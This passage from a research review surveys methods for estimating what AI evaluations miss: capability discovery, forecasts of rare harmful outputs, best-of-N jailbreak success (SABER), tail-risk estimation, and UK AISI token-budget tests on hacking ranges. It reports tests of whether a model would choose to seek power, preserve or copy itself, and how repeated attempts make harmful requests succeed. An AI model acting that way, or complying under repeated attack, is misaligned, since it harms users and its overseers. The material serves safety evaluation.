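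Li and colleagues tested the method by using part of their data to predict how many new items the rest would contain. The predictions closely matched the actual numbers, even when the researchers predicted three quarters of the data from the other quarter. That is a forecast for three times the sample, while the totals in the table are forecasts for 100 times the sample. As Böhme reports, Alon Orlitsky and colleagues proved in 2016 that forecasts of this kind can extend to only about log *n* times a sample of *n* answers, or about 13 times for 600,000 answers.

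Li and colleagues chose *t* = 100 because the estimates had levelled off by about *t* = 80. But the smoothed formula levels off whatever the data, because with *k* = 8 an item seen once can never add more than 8 to the estimate, however large *t* becomes. If Model B's 1,600 very rare kinds were theorems, the estimate would still level off long before the model ran out of theorems.

In a further test, the models answered 340 biomedical questions, and Li and colleagues counted the subject keywords attached to the questions that each model got right. The seen knowledge ratio was between 10% and 15% for every model. If every keyword had appeared exactly once, the formula would have given 15% for *k* = 6, 12% for *k* = 8 and 10% for *k* = 10. All nine results are within two percentage points of the value for the *k* that Li and colleagues used, so the ratio here reflects the smoothing more than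 the models.

Even an accurate total would cover only things that are easy to count. Li and colleagues point out that a model can know a theorem's name without understanding the theorem. They leave open how to count things such as proof techniques, which are much harder to tell apart automatically.

### Models that write the tests

Asking for a list of theorems turns up only theorems, so researchers have had language models invent tests to look for abilities that nobody thought to list.

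Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, call one model the scientist and the model under test the subject. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. The scientist reads a random selection of earlier tasks from an archive.
2. It writes a new type of task as a short computer program, with two examples and a way of scoring the answers, and can revise it up to five times.
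3. GPT-4o compares the task with the five most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task several times, and the result goes into the archive.

With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks and cost about $450. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but when another task told it to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, it answered 10 instead of 12. Human reviewers judged 92% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scores, though less often on very difficult tasks.

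The procedure has no rule for deciding when the search is complete. Lu and colleagues suggest repeating it until it has found "sufficiently many" types of task, and they stopped at a preset 5,000 rounds. About 20% of proposals were still new at that point, which they take as a sign that GPT-4o had more capabilities to find.

That 20% is not a discovery probability in the Good–Turing sense, because the scientist doesn't draw tasks from a fixed distribution. It sees earlier tasks and has instructions to propose something different. A new task also need not involve a new ability, since anyone can keep inventing puzzles that use the same skills. Even a rate of zero might only mean that the scientist had run out of ideas.

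Two of Lu and colleagues' experiments show how a search can look complete when it is not. In the first, three shorter runs with GPT-4o as the scientist, each from a different random start, found roughly the same range of tasks. In the second, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the scientist and produced 2,873 new tasks for the same subject, including many of a kind that GPT-4o had not proposed, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echoes. The first three runs' similar results therefore reflected the kinds of tasks GPT-4o tends to propose as well as the subject's abilities. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists.

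*Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search for a model's weaknesses. A "profiler" model is shown which questions from an existing benchmark the target model got right and wrong, often with the target's reasoning. The profiler guesses at a pattern behind the failures and writes new questions to test the guess. Software keeps the difficult, varied questions and groups them into descriptions of what goes wrong. This produced hundreds of descriptions in areas from contract law to politeness. One was that OpenAI's o3-mini tends to accept false statements that the prompt repeats.

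In their forecasting tests, Brown and colleagues checked whether the target model's probabilities were consistent. The probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, should equal the probability of both. The search ended when the profiler had found 30 questions on which the target's answers were inconsistent enough, and it then wrote roughly 30 more like them. This stopping rule is clear, but meeting it shows only that the target has at least 30 failures. In the politeness tests, new questions were still as difficult and varied as earlier ones when the search reached 160.

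The choice of profiler mattered here too. GPT-4o's average inconsistency score was 0.62 on questions written by DeepSeek-R1 and 0.33 on questions written by the weaker Llama 3.1 70B. An evaluator who had only the weaker profiler would have underestimated GPT-4o's inconsistency.

### What counts as a kind, and what the search can reach

All these estimates depend on how evaluators sort behaviours into kinds, so they can change even when the model's responses stay the same. In the example of 1,000 probes, if evaluators group the 20 one-off behaviours into five broader kinds, each seen four times, the estimated discovery probability drops from 2% to zero. If they treat every difference in wording as a new kind, all 1,000 responses are unique and the estimate is 100%. Evaluators should therefore choose categories that matter for their decision before they see the results.

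Sorting errors have a large effect because the estimate uses only the rarest kinds of behaviour. If software wrongly labels 1% of responses as new kinds, each different from the others, it adds ten false one-offs in 1,000 probes. Those ten would account for half of the estimated 2%.

The search must also be able to reach the behaviours that the estimate is meant to cover. Böhme compares a fuzzer that cannot produce certain inputs to a net that misses species smaller than its mesh. An ability that no probe can bring out, such as an exploit that needs a debugger, adds nothing to the discovery probability, which can fall to zero while the ability goes unnoticed. The estimates can therefore only suggest that a particular way of searching has little left to find, and can't establish capability set completeness, the condition that evaluators have listed every relevant capability.

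The error checks impose a similar limit. Böhme notes that a fuzzer may trigger an attack that gives a user forbidden privileges without any tool recognising it. Likewise, a language model could produce a dangerous chemical procedure that a judge without training in chemistry classifies as an "ordinary science answer".

### Rare behaviours can be the most harmful

Even when all the assumptions hold, a low discovery probability does not measure how harmful the unseen behaviours are, because the estimates use only how often each kind appeared. The record of 1,000 probes would look the same whether Model A's 20 unseen kinds were all odd ways of formatting a table or included a working plan for an attack on a power grid.

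Harmful behaviours may be among the rare ones, since developers train models not to show them. Brown and colleagues note that very rare but severe errors can account for most of the risk in specialised uses.

A small probability per response can also add up. If the discovery probability is one in a million and a model answers 100 million similar prompts a day, about 100 of the first day's answers will be of kinds the evaluators never saw.

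## Forecasting rare behaviours from a small test

A test that produces no harmful answers can still show how close the model came to giving one. A model that refuses a request 100 times in a row might comply once in 1,000 attempts or once in a billion. Evaluators who can measure such small probabilities can use their variation across the test queries to forecast the risk of a harmful answer over a far larger number of queries. The Good–Turing estimate, by contrast, uses only behaviours that have already appeared.

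### The strongest query in 100,000

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so they use a test of perhaps 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 100,000.

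An example with made-up numbers shows the pattern. Suppose the strongest query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the strongest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved. If it halves again with every further tenfold increase, the forecast is:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the strongest |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
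| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 32% |

In general, the method converts each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line to them:

ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*,

where *a* is negative. One query in *n* scores above the point where *S* = 1/*n*, so the forecast is

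ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

Converting back to probabilities gives −ln *p*(*n*) = e^(*b*/*a*) · *n*^(1/*a*). In the example, 1/*a* is about −0.3, which is why ten times as many queries halve the exponent.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate hundred-year floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. For one type, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a high threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues argue informally, without proof, that the Gumbel type should apply here.

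The forecast also yields the chance of at least one harmful answer overall, which can be high even if no single query is effective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model without safety training write 100,000 queries for each. They then calculated how likely several Claude models were to answer with a specific harmful sentence. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against up to 90,000 others.

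For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores, as well as the line to the top ten. The table gives the average error as a factor, so 10 means forecasts were typically ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the strongest query | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 | 4,500 |
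| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 | 330 |

An error factor of 47 is small compared with the range of the true probabilities, which ran from almost 1 down to about 10⁻⁴⁰, and 72% of the forecasts for the strongest query were within a factor of ten. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the bell curve's were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

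The probability of one exact sentence is a crude measure, because a model can word the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts for the strongest query were off by an average factor of 1.5, compared with 3 when assuming that no later query would be stronger than the strongest in the test. The forecasts reached at most 10,000 queries, and the probabilities were much higher to begin with.

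The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to test whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power, preserve itself or copy itself elsewhere. This time they varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Their forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice for each question was off by 5 percentage points on average. Forecasts are needed for the questions where no test prompt had pushed that probability above 50%. On those, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 points for the bell curve.

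### Success after many attempts

Attackers can also send the same request repeatedly. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) present SABER, a method for forecasting the share of harmful requests that will succeed at least once in *N* attempts.

If a request succeeds with probability θ per attempt, *N* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − θ)^*N*. Some requests succeed far more easily than others, and SABER assumes that their success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(β−1), where α and β set the shape. Multiplying this by (1 − θ)^*N* only changes β to β + *N*, which makes the average easy to work out. The share of requests that are still unsuccessful after *N* attempts is

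Γ(α+β)/Γ(β) · Γ(β+*N*)/Γ(α+β+*N*),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For large *N*, the second fraction is close to *N*^(−α). Therefore

success by *N* attempts ≈ 1 − Γ(α+β)/Γ(β) · *N*^(−α).

If α = 0.3 and β = 1, the average success rate for a single attempt is α/(α+β) = 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. This uses the exact mean of the Beta distribution, since the approximation is poor for one attempt. For 1,000 attempts, the approximation puts the share of requests that never succeed at Γ(1.3)/Γ(1) × 1,000^(−0.3) = 0.897 × 0.126, or about 11%, so about 89% succeed at least once. Each tenfold increase in attempts halves the share that has not yet succeeded.

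The variation in success rates between requests matters a great deal. If every request had the same 23% success rate, 20 attempts would succeed at least once on 99.5% of them. With this Beta distribution, they succeed on only 64%, because many requests have rates close to zero.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two automatic judges. From 100 attempts per request, they forecast the success rate after 1,000. They used a version of the formula that starts from the measured success rate at 100 attempts and takes only α from the fit. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's measured success rate as exact, was off by 12.04 points, largely because it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

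These results are good, but the forecasts extrapolated only by a factor of ten. In eight of the twelve combinations, attacks had succeeded on more than 90% of requests by the thousandth attempt, so those forecasts had little room to be too high. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, the worst by 6 points.

SABER needs only a record of which attempts succeeded, so outsiders can use it on a model they reach over the internet. It also shows why a ranking based on single attempts can mislead. On the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changed letters and capitals did worse than a trained attack, but it overtook the trained attack by the fifteenth.

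### Measuring probabilities too small to sample

Both forecasts start from measured probabilities, and measuring a small probability by direct sampling takes many answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces that number by changing the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common. It then recovers the original model's rate by importance weighting, applied here to answers instead of test questions. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and measured probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

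Another approach uses two versions of a model, one of which fails more often. Evaluators blend the two models' word probabilities in different proportions, measure the failure rate where failures are common, and extend the trend to the safer model. One such method, logit-path extrapolation, from May 2026, fits a line to several blends. In a test on the small model Qwen 3 4B, it matched direct sampling at identifying which apparently safe prompts would eventually produce a harmful answer, while using up to 30 times fewer answers.

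Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need failures from only one blend. For each failure, they calculate how quickly the logarithm of its probability would change if the blend changed slightly. The average of these rates is the slope of the trend. In their main example, further training had taught a model to compare secret passwords without the time taken revealing information about them. The trained model typically made no mistakes in 2,000 answers. A blend that strongly reversed the effect of the training made 124 mistakes in 1,024 answers, which was enough to estimate both that blend's failure rate and the slope.

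Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling, for rates as low as 1 in 100,000. However, the trend has to stay straight over a long distance. If the failure rate falls from 12% in the blend to 1 in 100,000 in the real model, a 10% error in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of about 2.6.

All three methods need the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, and two of them also need an altered version of the model. Developers have both, but outside evaluators often don't. The methods can also miss failures that the altered model doesn't share. If a model makes two kinds of security mistake equally often and the altered model makes only one of them, the weighted estimate will usually be about half the true rate. Reichherzer and colleagues found that weighting sometimes produced large errors on longer pieces of code, where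 failures took several forms, and that extending the trend avoided these errors.

### Estimating without examples of failure

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, want to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without finding any input that causes one, which they call low-probability estimation. Their paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes looking inside the model for the conditions that would have to coincide. If a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1 input in 100, independently of the others, the estimate is (1/100)^20, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

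The difficulty is the assumption of independence. The simplest version of the method describes the typical activity in the first layer of the network, uses that to predict the second, and so on. The center gives an example of how this fails. One layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer calculates it again and checks whether the two answers agree. They always do, but a method that doesn't keep information about how the first answer was calculated treats the answers as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

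When the Alignment Research Center published the proposal, its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by the center's Jacob Hilton, says the center has since moved to simpler networks with random weights. Results on those networks are better. In the center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, an algorithm with about the same computing budget as *N* random samples sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N* with an error below 30%. Nobody has yet shown this for a large trained language model. The approach also requires full access to the model, a precise description of the inputs, and an automatic way to detect a catastrophe.

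*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses an intermediate method for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It splits a rare event into stages, each of which brings the model closer to the output in question. If 1% of inputs reach the first stage, 1% of those reach the second and 1% of those reach the third, the event has a probability of one in a million, but each stage is common enough to measure.

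### When the unseen tail differs from the visible one

Jones and colleagues' method and SABER both assume that untested queries or attempts continue the pattern of the tested ones. This assumption can be false in several ways.

Some requests may never succeed, for example because a filter blocks every answer on the topic. SABER's Beta distribution doesn't allow for this, so its forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase. Suppose 20% of requests can never succeed and the rest follow the earlier distribution, with α = 0.3 and β = 1. Evaluators who extend the trend between 50 and 100 attempts would forecast 73% success after 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 71%, so a check at that point would suggest that the method works. After a million attempts, they would forecast 90%, but the true figure is 79%.

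Evaluators can't show that a request will never produce a harmful answer just by repeating it many times. Angell and colleagues sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five models. The share of requests that had produced at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% after one attempt to 74% after 10,000 with Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.3% to 18% with Olmo 3 7B. By the rule of three, 10,000 answers with no harmful ones show only that a request's rate of harmful answers is probably below 0.03%, so the true rate could be zero or 1 in 5,000.

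Zeros are less of a problem when the line is fitted only to the top ten scores. But if fewer than ten queries in a test produce the behaviour, there are too few points for the fit. In such cases, Jones and colleagues sampled 500 answers per query instead of 100.

A query that works far better than the rest causes more trouble. Suppose that, in the example where the forecast for 100,000 queries was 10%, 1 query in 20,000 uses an unusual trick that works half the time. The correct figure for 100,000 queries is then 50%, but almost no test with 1,000 queries gives that answer. About 95% of such tests contain no query with the trick and still give a forecast of 10%. If a test does contain one, that query becomes the highest of the ten points and tilts the line so much that the forecast rises above 99.9%.

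Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that this kind of error happens in practice. Using real user messages marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. Jones and colleagues' forecasts had more often been too high, which Schwarzer and Niekum show is because chance tends to make a line fitted to few points overshoot. The results probably differ because Jones and colleagues' queries for each question all came from one model with one set of instructions, while real messages are a mixture of many kinds, some of them rare.

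The last problem is that users' queries may differ from those in the test. If the strongest queries are ten times as common among users as in the test, 100,000 user queries carry the same risk as a million test queries, and the forecast in the example should be 32% instead of 10%. Evaluators rarely know how much more common these queries are among users. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even two very similar distributions of queries can have very different extremes once the number of queries is large enough. Attackers also learn from failed attempts, whereas the method treats every query as an independent draw. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

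### Deciding whether the fit is good enough

A forecast changes what evaluators need to know before they stop. They no longer have to ask whether they have found everything, since the method expects them to have missed the worst queries. They have to ask whether the fit is good enough to extrapolate to the number of queries they expect in use. (The same question arises for forecasts over larger token budgets.)

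Evaluators can easily check part of this. If they have 1,000 queries, they can fit the line to 100 of them and see how well it predicts the other 900. They can also repeat the fit with different random subsets, or with the top 20 scores instead of the top ten. If the forecasts vary widely, they need more queries. When Jones and colleagues averaged forecasts from many test sets, the typical error for the share of queries above a set probability fell from a factor of 6 to 2.4. Much of the original error was therefore due to chance.

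Testers could reasonably stop when further queries no longer change the forecast enough to affect the decision, although a stable forecast can still be wrong. In the example of the unusual trick, most tests of 1,000 queries would agree on 10%. A check within the test also provides no evidence about queries a hundred times rarer than any in it. Feng and colleagues can calculate a confidence interval for SABER, but it covers only chance errors and assumes that the Beta distribution is right. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work. Neither method can therefore certify that a behaviour is rarer than some limit without assuming something about the tail that the test cannot confirm.

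Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead, by training it so that its worst results fall on the line. They tried this on a small model instructed never to reveal a password. Strong attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none. The training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made the model far less likely to reveal the password. On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 3.

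A model might learn to score well without becoming safer. The score in the password test depended only on the first word of the reply, so the model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original revealed the password in 388 of its replies, including 170 where it did so only after the first word, while the trained version revealed it in none.

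## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with larger token budgets

At each step of a task, an AI agent reads what has happened so far, decides what to do next and runs a command. Evaluators have to end the run at some point, usually when the agent has used up its token budget, the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) it may read and write on one task. During 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, raised these budgets to find out how many failures happened only because the run ended too soon. Scores rose on most of its tests, and on several they were still rising at the largest budget it tried.

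An agent can use up a budget of millions of tokens in relatively few steps, because it rereads its history each time. With a history of 100,000 tokens, 100 steps use about 10 million tokens.

### The March result on cyber tasks

Until late 2025, longer runs mostly raised costs and rarely improved results, because agents lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this had changed. AISI and Irregular, a security company, each tested models released before and during November 2025 on a selection of their private hacking tasks, with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

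The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones.

Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling. At the same pace, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens.

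Single runs were still cheap, at about $10 on average and never more than $60. The expense comes from running many tasks many times. AISI says its samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it couldn't fully separate the models' effect from the scaffold's.

Irregular suggested choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants successes cheaply, but testing at that budget can miss rare abilities.

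Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks after 1 million tokens each, solves another 8 after 40 million each, and never solves the rest. Counting failed attempts, testing uses an average of 2 million tokens per success with a limit of 1 million, and about 43 million with a limit of 50 million. Evaluators who chose the lower limit to save tokens would miss that the model can solve the eight harder tasks, which may be the ones that matter for safety.

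### Two simulated networks

Most of these tasks test a single skill, but a cyber range is a simulated network that an agent has to attack in a long chain of steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, also from March, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. The agent needs 32 steps to steal data from a company's protected database in The Last Ones, and seven to attack an industrial control system in Cooling Tower.

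Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI observed no plateau. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. The best single run completed 22 steps. On Cooling Tower, even the most recent models averaged fewer than two steps.

By May, models had completed both attacks, which might still have seemed well out of reach in March. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, a newer version of that model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

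### Seven benchmarks

AISI's next study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), went beyond hacking. It tested six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The models were Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The study also reused AISI's earlier data from The Last Ones and from 71 narrower hacking tasks. Those data covered a partly different set of models.

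On the five main benchmarks, all models used the same simple scaffold, with three features that gave them more room:

- A budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. The cyber tests had allowed 50 million or 100 million.
- Context compaction. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary and carried on.
- Resubmission. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. A separate model ended the attempt if three or more answers in a row amounted to the same thing.

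Each model attempted every task ten times. In five attempts, the software reported whether each answer was correct. In the other five, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

The results form a capability curve, which shows the score at every token budget instead of only the largest. If κ_i is the number of tokens that attempt *i* had used when it first gave a correct answer, the score at budget *t* is the share of attempts with κ_i ≤ *t*. One long attempt therefore shows what would have happened at every smaller budget.

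These curves cannot fall, because a correct answer counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in attempts without feedback, scores were lower on most benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain beyond usual budget | Models still improving at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
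| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | all six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | mixed |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | a minority |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | none |
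| Narrow hacking tasks | 71 | – | 50 million | – | all ten |
| The Last Ones | 1 | – | 100 million | – | three of five |

In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarised this work and reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The June paper's gains were only 1.3 and 0.3 points because it measured them from the top of the range that evaluators already use. Most of the improvement must therefore come within that range, and evaluators who work at the bottom of it would miss a great deal. Readers often can't tell which limit applied, since 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token limit.

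On Humanity's Last Exam, feedback mattered as much as the number of tokens. Resubmission added 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they weren't. With feedback, a model can try its plausible guesses until one is right. Such feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether an exploit works, but less so for someone who wants advice on an open question and can't check the answer.

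### Why HealthBench looked flat

HealthBench scores answers to medical questions against criteria that doctors wrote. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and another 10 million tokens barely raised them. This plateau does not necessarily mean that the models had reached the limit of their medical ability.

However, almost no attempt used all 10 million of its tokens. Without feedback, every attempt on HealthBench ended because the model was repeating itself. The flat curve therefore shows that the models ran out of new answers under these rules, and gives little evidence about what they could do if they used 10 million tokens productively.

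McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total token budget. For this comparison, they counted an answer as a success if it scored above 0.38, the median of each attempt's best score. Switching to ten shorter attempts raised the share of tasks with at least one success from 50% to 78%. On FrontierMath, where progress takes longer, the same change added less than 3 points.

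Part of the HealthBench gain may come from grading errors. An AI model graded the answers, and in a check against two stronger models, it scored 17% of answers at least 0.2 too high and 18% at least 0.2 too low. A task counts as solved if any of its ten answers passes, so scores that are too high add successes, while scores that are too low often don't remove any. This counts against McFadyen and colleagues' argument that such errors cancel out on average. If the errors were independent, ten answers that each deserved 0.2 would have about an 84% chance of including one that passed. The real effect is probably smaller because the errors cluster on particular questions.

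### Why long tasks run out of tokens first

A fixed token budget restricts long tasks more than short ones. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time the task would take a skilled person. It used 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. Tasks that would take a person a minute took an agent thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks took millions, and week-long tasks took billions.

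A limit of 2.5 million tokens is therefore ample for short tasks but ends many long ones before the agent could have finished. The resulting failures are concentrated among the longest tasks, where we would also expect failures if the model lacked the ability. On The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The exact relationship is less clear. AISI reports that the number of tokens needed grows as a power of human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A one-hour task should then need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, which would be hundreds of thousands instead of millions. The comparison also leaves out tasks that no agent solved, including those that would have needed more tokens than any agent had, which probably makes the relationship look less steep than it is.

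This matters for one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model has an 80% chance of success. To estimate it, evaluators fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the success rates on tasks of different lengths. A common form is

*P*(*h*) = 1 / (1 + (*h*/*H*)^*s*),

where *h* is the length of the task, *H* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *s* sets how quickly success falls. Solving for *P* = 0.8 gives *h* = *H* · (1/4)^(1/*s*). If *s* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

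AISI estimated that the most capable models had an 80% horizon on hacking tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. It had estimated that horizons on these tasks doubled every 4.7 months at the lower budget, but for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. A trend 60% steeper than a 4.7-month doubling time would increase horizons about 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold.

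These figures are based on few long tasks. In May, AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in that version of the suite. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI said then that it kept this low limit partly because, without it, models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The direction of the effect is convincing, but the 14-hour estimate could easily be wrong by a wide margin.

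### Runs that end before the answer is known

When evaluators stop an unsuccessful run at 50 million tokens, they learn only that success would have taken more than 50 million, if it came at all. Statisticians call such data censored. Similarly, a five-year medical trial shows that the surviving patients lived at least five years, but not how much longer they will live.

Counting stopped runs as failures is correct if every run has the same limit and the claim is about that limit. It misleads when runs stop at different points. Suppose 40 of 100 runs succeed within 10 million tokens. To save money, the evaluators stop 30 of the 60 unsolved runs, chosen at random, and continue the other 30 to 50 million tokens, where 10 more succeed. Counting the stopped runs as failures gives a success rate of 50% at 50 million tokens. An analysis that treats them as censored applies the continuing runs'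 one-third success rate to all 60 runs that were unsolved at 10 million, which gives 40% + 60% × 1/3 = 60%.

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) uses censored runs to predict how much time or how many tokens an agent will need for a task. Its method records how much each run had used when the agent succeeded or was cut off, whichever came first. It uses these records to calculate an upper bound on the amount needed, designed to hold for a chosen share of tasks, and to set how long the agent may work on each new task.

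AISI describes its own method for time horizons as a "penalised-logistic fit to token-censored success rates". This seems to mean that it took long runs, calculated the success rate at each smaller token limit, and fitted a separate curve for each limit. If so, successes that came after a limit counted as failures at that limit. The method shows how much success a limit of 2.5 million tokens misses, without repeating the runs. The penalty discourages extreme estimates. When a model solves almost every task, any sufficiently long horizon fits the results about equally well, so the penalty is useful but also partly determines the estimate.

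An analysis of censored runs has to assume that the runs that stopped early would have been as likely to succeed as those that continued. Choosing at random which runs to stop ensures this, but the June paper's rule of ending repetitive attempts does not, because a model that repeats itself is probably less likely to succeed than one still trying new things.

Any such analysis also fails to show what a model would do with more tokens than the longest run used. Two models could have identical results up to 50 million tokens even if one would solve every remaining task at 60 million and the other would never solve them.

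### Stopping when results stop rising

AISI is developing "minimum informative budgets" to determine how many tokens a test should allow. These depend on a model's reach, meaning the hardest tasks it can solve. Evaluators would raise the budget until extra tokens no longer helped the model solve new tasks, and only then treat the remaining failures as informative. AISI is also developing ways to forecast results at high budgets from runs with smaller ones. These forecasts face the same difficulty as other forecasts beyond the tested range.

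AISI's tool optstop shows evaluators when they have measured a score precisely at one particular token limit. In one of Pilditch's tests, the same model completed writing tasks with limits of 50, 500 and 5,000 tokens, which produced low, medium and high scores. The tool stopped the testing early every time, and it stopped earliest at the tightest limit, after about 54 of 2,000 planned trials. The low score was precise, but it mainly reflected how little the model was allowed to write.

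A rule for budgets needs a definition of "stopped rising". McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain over the last doubling of the budget and converted it to a rate per tenfold increase:

*g* = [*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

where *y* is the score in percentage points. They described growth below 1 point per tenfold increase as weak, which amounts to less than 0.3 points over the last doubling.

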